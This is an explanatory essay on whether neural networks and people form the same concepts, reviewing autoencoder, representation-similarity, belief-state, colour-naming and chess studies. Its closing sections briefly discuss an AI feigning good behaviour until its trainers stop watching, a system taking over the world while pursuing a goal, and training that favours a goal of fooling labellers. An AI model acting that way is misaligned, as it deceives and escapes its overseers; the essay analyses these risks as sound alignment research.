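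Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting values. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features were similar enough. In a small model, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, 42% were shared. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared.

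Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, though on average they were harder to interpret than the shared ones. With nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was greater with smaller dictionaries, longer training or an older type of autoencoder.

This counts against the idea that sparse autoencoders reveal a network's one true set of concepts. It is much weaker evidence against Chan, Lang and Jenner's claim 1b, that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Paulo and Belrose studied one network at a time, so their results don't show whether separately trained networks share concepts. A network might have a definite set that this method fails to find, or the features that different autoencoders share might be the natural ones. Still, before researchers can use these features to show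 that two networks have the same concepts, they have to show that the method produces the same features when repeated on a single network.

Networks with identical behaviour can be organised very differently. Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Some had evolved on a website where people repeatedly chose which images to develop further, and others had learned to copy the finished image by *gradient descent*, the usual training method, which reduces error through many small corrections. The evolved networks tended to have separate controls for meaningful features of the picture. The others had what the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation", in which pieces of one concept are scattered and mixed with pieces of others. Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agreement in behaviour doesn't imply shared structure.

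### When equal predictions require similar representations

For some kinds of network, there are conditions under which equal predictions do guarantee similar representations. Many language models and classifiers calculate the probability of an answer y, given an input x, as

P(y|x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Z(x).

f(x) is the network's representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for each possible answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

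Suppose a second network, with representations f′ and answer vectors g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. If you compare the probabilities of an answer y and some fixed answer y₀, Z cancels out, which leaves

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Each answer y gives one such equation. If f(x) has 768 numbers and the answer vectors vary in all 768 directions, there are enough equations to solve for f(x). The solution is f(x) = A f′(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next words, so its answer vectors can easily vary in all 768 directions. Two networks with exactly the same predictions therefore have the same representation up to a linear transformation.

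A linear transformation can stretch representations along one direction. Suppose we multiply the first number in every representation by 100 and divide the first number in every answer vector by 100. The network's predictions don't change, but the first number now largely determines which inputs are neighbours. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have low neighbour overlap.

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) proves that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. In its construction, as the answer vectors grow longer, both networks assign nearly all their probability to the same answers, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. The two networks can still arrange the inputs completely differently.

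Two networks can make almost the same predictions even when no linear transformation turns one's representations into the other's. Suppose each network arranges four labels like the points of a compass. Network 1 puts "cat" opposite "car" and "dog" opposite "bus", while Network 2 puts "cat" opposite "dog" and "car" opposite "bus". Both give each picture a vector f(x) that points towards the vector g(y) of its correct label, and f(x) · g(y) is 10 for the correct label, 0 for the labels on either side and −10 for the opposite one. Both networks then give the correct label a probability of 99.99%. Their predictions differ only in how the remaining 0.01% is divided among the wrong labels, which comes to about 0.0007 bits by the usual measure. But a linear transformation keeps opposite vectors opposite, so it can't turn Network 1's arrangement, where "cat" is opposite "car", into Network 2's,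 where it isn't.

The exact theorem rules this out only by relying on tiny probabilities of wrong answers, which barely affect a network's score in training. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee likewise requires predictions to agree exactly. But Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter measure of how much predictions differ, and a small difference by this measure implies similar representations. In their experiments with artificial data, wider networks differed less by this measure and had more similar representations.

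### Networks that track an ideal observer's beliefs

In an artificial world, researchers can calculate what the best possible predictor would compute and look for it inside a network. One such world is a *hidden Markov process*, which moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer can't see the states but can keep a probability for each one and update it by Bayes's rule after each symbol.

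Suppose there are three hidden states and the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each. The next symbol is an A, which the first state produces 80% of the time and the other two produce 10% of the time. The belief becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The observer then adjusts it for the chance that the process has moved to another state.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, you can draw each belief as a point in a triangle. Every possible history of symbols gives a point, and for some processes the points form a fractal. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same forecast of the whole future, so they belong to the same causal state.

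In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a process of this kind called Mess3. The network learned only to predict the next symbol. They looked for a linear map from its *residual stream*, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, onto the triangle. The result closely matched the fractal they had calculated for the ideal observer. The network's predictions improved as the match improved.

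Unlike transformers, recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and have to store what they need from the past in a fixed amount of memory. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) cites work that found the same geometry in these networks, also in linear form, and describes it as independent of architecture. Transformers build up a running belief too, even though they have less need for one because they can look back at earlier symbols.

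This is probably the clearest case of networks reaching a representation that theory had predicted, but it is a very easy one. The process has three hidden states and the network has far more capacity than it needs, so the experiment doesn't test which beliefs an agent would keep if it couldn't store them all. Shai and colleagues also had to know the correct beliefs before they could fit the map. The fit shows that the network contains those beliefs in an accessible form, but the network may contain other things too.

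A theory of why different networks find the same structure is still at an early stage. Many internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) looks for what these mechanisms have in common by finding a minimal model of the behaviour. If training favours simple mechanisms, networks might end up close to this model.

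### World, data or training?

Separately trained networks might have similar representations for at least three reasons. The world may have a structure that any good predictor has to learn, as Huh and colleagues and Wentworth believe. The networks may have learned from similar human-made data. Engineers may also have built and trained them in similar ways. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change one factor while keeping the others fixed.

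| Experiment | What differed | What stayed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two vision networks | Photographs of objects or places | Human photographers, type of network |
| Translating text embeddings | Base model, training data | Human-written text, training objective |
| Comparing vision and language models | Type of input | People's choice of what to photograph and describe |
| Networks that draw the same picture | Training method | Behaviour |
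| Belief states in transformers and recurrent networks | Type of network | Artificial data, training to predict |

The belief-state experiments are the only ones in the table without human-made data. Two types of network learned the same belief states, so neither human concepts nor a particular architecture can explain the agreement. This supports the first explanation, but only for a world of symbols with three hidden states. Both types were also trained by gradient descent, which could itself explain the agreement.

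The networks that drew the same picture are evidence for the third explanation, since the training method seems to have changed how they were organised inside. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* also supports it. A text network with 109 million adjustable numbers, trained with an objective closer to the one in the paper's theorem, aligned better with vision networks than language models 660 times its size did. The objective shouldn't make such a large difference if only the structure of the world mattered. The theorem suggests that the two explanations could be reconciled if the world determines the representation only for networks whose training compares the same states of that world.

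Human-made data is the hardest factor to remove. Koepke and colleagues expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree about broad categories. Captions add to the problem because the people who write them describe what people tend to notice in a picture. A language model trained on such text could acquire our categories even if they aren't natural for any other kind of mind.

A result about colour partly avoids this problem. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they appear together in small photographs, and separately from language models trained only on text. The two methods gave roughly the same layout, which also resembled the one that people perceive. Nobody chose the photographs to teach a network how orange relates to red, though people did choose what to photograph, and the text came from writers with human colour vision.

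*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the further possibility that some of the reported agreement comes from accidental correlations rather than a shared reality. The kind of calibration Gröger and colleagues use removes agreement that would also appear in shuffled data, but not agreement caused by a misleading pattern in both networks' training data, such as cows often being photographed in green fields.

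None of these studies tests directly for natural latents. Researchers could do so by checking whether the part of the representation that two networks share satisfies mediation and redundancy across two separate parts of the world. The networks would also need training data that people hadn't selected. For example, one network could learn from cameras at randomly chosen places and another from microphones at the same places, both without captions or labels. If both learned to represent passing vehicles, human categories would be a much less likely explanation for the similarity.

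## Do machines form the concepts that people use?

Machines form many of the broad categories that people use, at least when they learn from material that people have made. They differ from people much more in how they relate the things within a category, and their concepts often don't match human concepts one to one. Convergence among machines wouldn't show that they form the concepts people use, because networks could all share concepts that no person has.

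### Learning a word from a few examples

Wentworth's evidence about people includes how quickly they learn words. Suppose someone invents the word "dax", points at objects, and says whether each one is a dax. With 1,000 objects, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide them into daxes and everything else. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so a learner who considered every division equally likely would need to hear about all 1,000 objects. If only 100,000 of the divisions were plausible meanings, about 17 well-chosen objects could be enough. People often need only a few examples, so they must start with a short list of likely meanings, and speaker and listener must have nearly the same list.

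Wentworth thinks the list comes from the world. On his view, there is a natural concept of a tree but no other natural concept that is only slightly different, so a rough indication is enough to pick it out. But people could also share a list because they have the same kind of brain and similar upbringings. Quick word learning is therefore good evidence that people form the same concepts as each other, but not that a machine would form them too.

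Even people don't always form the same concepts. Some traditional Pacific navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island off to one side and following its position relative to the stars. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins discusses how Western researchers struggled to understand this method. Some thought the island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may not even exist. The navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above. As with the honeybees' dances, each side could learn the other's method with effort, but a machine with different tools might have no reason to learn our concepts.

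### Colour words

The spectrum is continuous, but languages divide it into a few named colours. In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues used the information bottleneck to study how well languages do this. In their model, a speaker sees a colour and says a word, and a listener tries to infer the colour. A more detailed vocabulary gives the listener more information but takes more bits. The researchers found that many languages are close to the best possible tradeoff, even though the languages differ from one another.

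Suppose, for example, that a colour wheel has 12 equally spaced hues, all equally common. A language with three colour words does best if each word covers four neighbouring hues, but the boundaries can go in four places, all equally good. If two languages' boundaries are two hues apart, each word in one language is split evenly between two words in the other. Hearing a word in the first language leaves you with one bit of uncertainty about which word the second would use.

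A language with six words might differ from these much less. If it splits the meaning of each of the first language's three words in two, you can always translate its words into that language, though not the other way round. Some differences between real languages could arise this way, because one language makes finer distinctions than another.

Human colour vision is less symmetrical than the colour wheel, so some boundaries between colours are better than others. The colour study therefore supports what Maxwell called the useful abstraction hypothesis, that different agents find good summaries and often share them. It gives weaker support for a unique set of concepts, because the best vocabulary depends on how many bits a language uses, and quite different vocabularies can be nearly as good. The best vocabulary also depends on how human eyes work, so a machine with other sensors might do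 best with different colour categories.

### Comparing language models with people

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how typical items were of a category. A robin, for example, is a very typical bird. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three of these studies, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the data with the internal vectors of more than 40 language models.

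They first sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the clusters matched the categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for vectors at a model's input and 0.55 for those at its best layer. BERT-large scored 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that learn from which words occur near each other, scored about as well as recent models. The categories are therefore easy to find in text, but this may be because the people who wrote the text already used them.

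The models matched people's judgements much less well on which items were typical. If a model organised birds as people do, its vector for "robin" would be closer than its vector for "penguin" to its vector for "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings of typicality was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models designed to generate text.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people do. Their score for a set of categories is the number of bits the categories convey about the items plus the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But the distances came from the models' own vectors, and the clustering method works by making those distances small. Human categories would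 probably score worse even if they were perfectly efficient for people. In the colour study, which measured errors by human perception, people were close to the optimum.

### Do the individual concepts match?

People and models can sort things into the same categories and still describe those things differently. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the separate features behind people's and models' judgements of similarity. The task was to choose the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854 everyday objects. They compared about 4.7 million human choices with the same number each from ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw pictures of them.

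For each set of choices, the researchers scored every object on 66 features, keeping the scores non-negative and mostly close to zero, and adjusted the scores to predict which object would be the odd one out. Many of the features were easy to name. An almond, for example, scored highly on features related to food. The features were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the procedure 20 times, 37 of ChatGPT's 66 features came out almost the same. The sparse autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose tested were less consistent.

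By this measure, 31 of ChatGPT's features and 42 of Gemini's matched a human feature. People, ChatGPT and Gemini all had features for animals, food and transport. Only people had features for red, black and white, while the models had separate features for things like headwear, livestock and frozen treats. Some of the models' features combined two human ones. For example, Gemini's feature for insects overlapped with people's features for animals and for disgusting things.

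However, Du and colleagues counted two features as a match if their correlation was above 0.4. At that level, one feature accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, so some matches may be loose. The two models are also several generations old. The study does provide some evidence that the similarity goes beyond answers to one task, since Gemini's features predicted patterns of activity in people's brains nearly as well as the human features did.

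The missing colour features fit a broader pattern. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. Models without experience of the world matched people on some features of a concept but not on those that involve the senses and movement. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only on text form a shared conceptual structure that predicts people's judgements and resembles patterns of brain activity. The two findings are compatible if text conveys how concepts relate to one another but leaves out much of what things look and feel like. This explanation also fits Harwood's argument that agents with different senses will form different concepts.

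### Reorganising a vision model

Vision models learn from pictures, which text-only models lack, but they often miss broad relationships that are obvious to people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked 473 people to choose the odd one out from sets of three pictures. Some sets contained very different things, some contained things of one kind, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often a model and a typical person each made the same choice as most people. Random guessing would match the majority 33% of the time.

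| Type of comparison | One person | Standard vision models | Models retrained on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Things of one kind | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Category boundaries | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

One standard image classifier did hardly better than guessing when the three things were very different from one another. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Much newer systems that handle both text and images, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did only about as well as the better vision models.

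To retrain the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first found the linear transformation of one large vision model's vectors that best predicted people's choices. The transformed model agreed with people 61.7% of the time on a standard set of objects. The highest agreement that could be expected was about 66.7%, because the human answers were inconsistent. The researchers then used the transformed model to judge many new pictures, and trained the other models to copy its judgements.

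A linear transformation can only mix and reweight what a network already represents. The large model must therefore have contained most of the information behind people's choices but arranged it differently, which is convergence only in the weak sense.

With the human arrangement, the retrained models were also better at recognising a category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 tests, and they coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture. This is some evidence that our broad categories reflect the world and aren't just quirks of the human brain. But people chose the categories in those tests, so a model that groups things as people do has an advantage. The retrained models also became more similar to one another, unsurprisingly, because they had all copied the same teacher.

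The first column of the table shows that a typical person agreed with the majority only 62% of the time when the pictures were of very different things. This is a problem for any test of human-compatibility, because if people organise the same objects differently, there may be no single human arrangement for a machine to match.

### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

A machine that outperforms people at a task may use concepts that people have never needed. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs play far better than people, and human players have named many of their own ideas. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers,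 which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". A less dramatic explanation is that the last layers have to choose a move, and a network may no longer need a separate record of who controls the centre once it has used that information. A test for human concepts can show that they have faded, but not what has replaced them.

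In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues looked directly for machine concepts that replace human ones. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it can't have copied its concepts from people, although people invented the game.

When AlphaZero considers a move, it compares possible continuations. The researchers took the internal vectors z⁺ for positions along a continuation it preferred and z⁻ for positions along one it rejected. They then searched for a simple vector v that separated the two:

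v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ for each pair of continuations.

Such a vector points towards something AlphaZero favours in those positions. The researchers kept a vector only if another AI system could learn the concept from examples and the concept seemed new to human chess.

They then tested whether people could learn the remaining concepts. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that involved a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four improved. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

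This is encouraging for claim 1c, that general-purpose minds can learn one another's abstractions. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as people learn words, without needing definitions. However, there were only four of them, and practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers had also discarded any concepts that the other AI system couldn't learn, so we can't tell how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. A player who chooses better moves may also have learned a useful rule of thumb instead of AlphaZero's own concept.

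### What would follow if the concepts matched?

If machines use our concepts, researchers could match the variables inside a network to things people recognise. Wentworth's long-term aim is to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that finds the natural abstractions in any environment and displays them in a standard form. Running it on the real world would test human-compatibility directly, because it should find things like trees and cars. Researchers could then look for the same abstractions inside an AI system.

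The AlphaZero study suggests that this could work even for concepts that people don't have yet. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects the study to AI researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods for finding concepts without human labels should still work on systems that know more than we do. People could then learn the unfamiliar concepts, as the grandmasters did, and use them to check what a system was planning.

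Designers could also use a shared concept to give an AI system a goal. Wentworth's example is a system that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If the designers describe a strawberry with a checklist, a capable system might satisfy the checklist with a piece of painted wax. If the system already has the concept of a strawberry, they only have to identify which of its concepts they mean. Wentworth adds that this wouldn't make the system safe, because it might break every vase in the room or take over the world while producing a real strawberry.

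Avoiding that would require pointing the system at something much broader, such as what people value. Several objections to the hypothesis concern whether anyone could do this.

### Understanding people and caring about them

A system can understand a concept without caring about it. A doctor and a poisoner have the same concept of a lethal dose. If an AI system wanted something its trainers didn't, understanding what they wanted would help it behave well until they stopped watching. But a system that understands its trainers early on may be more likely to adopt the goal they intended. Convergence on concepts doesn't determine which of these will happen.

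Human values may not be natural abstractions. Wentworth distinguishes between values and the things that people value, such as trees, cars and other people. He once gave at least an 85% chance that the things people value are natural abstractions, but he was less certain about the values.

A reader of Wentworth's 2021 essay raised one reason for doubt, drawing on the work of Steve Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety. The reader argued that people understand the world mainly through the neocortex, which seems to use one general method of learning, while other parts of the brain, which evolution has shaped in much more detail, strongly influence what people want. A machine might therefore discover our concept of a tree by studying trees, but if our concept of justice depends on social instincts particular to our species, the machine could not discover it without studying people.

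Wentworth has a partial answer to this. If only one tree were left, most of its DNA sequence wouldn't help you predict anything far away. But there are many similar trees, so the DNA they share is useful for predictions in many places. Billions of people likewise have roughly the same instincts and act on them, so learning about those instincts would help any system that has to predict people. But the instincts may take a lot of information to describe. A system with limited memory would keep a simplified version, and what it left out would depend on its own goals.

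Human purposes can also change a concept. Under American law, owning land used to mean owning everything above it. When aeroplanes arrived, the law changed so that landowners couldn't stop them from flying over. Wentworth sees this as people correcting a poor definition of a concept they already had. You could also say that people changed the concept of ownership because they wanted to fly. If so, a machine would have to know what people want before it could work out what they mean by "own".

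Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, has raised a different problem: there may be too many natural abstractions. "What people say they want" and "what people approve of when asked" are both close to "what people want". All three are useful for predicting human behaviour, so a capable system would probably have all of them. Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are discrete doesn't solve this problem, because these concepts, though distinct, agree in so many cases that a rough indication of the intended one might pick out another.

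Suppose designers label 10,000 outcomes as good or bad, and 1% of the outcomes fool them. A system that aims for outcomes that are actually good will disagree with about 100 of the labels, while one that aims for outcomes the designers would *call* good will agree with all of them. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore favours the wrong goal, and adding more labels of the same kind strengthens that preference.

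One possible solution is to let the system learn about the world without labels first, then use a small number of labels to select one of the concepts it already has. If the selected concept is "good", describing the labelling errors takes about 0.08 bits per label. If "what the designers would call good" takes 50 more bits to specify, "good" gives the shorter total description until there are about 620 labels. But a system that already has a detailed model of its designers might need only a few extra bits to specify what they would call good. Even 100 labels could then be too many, because describing their errors takes about 8 bits.
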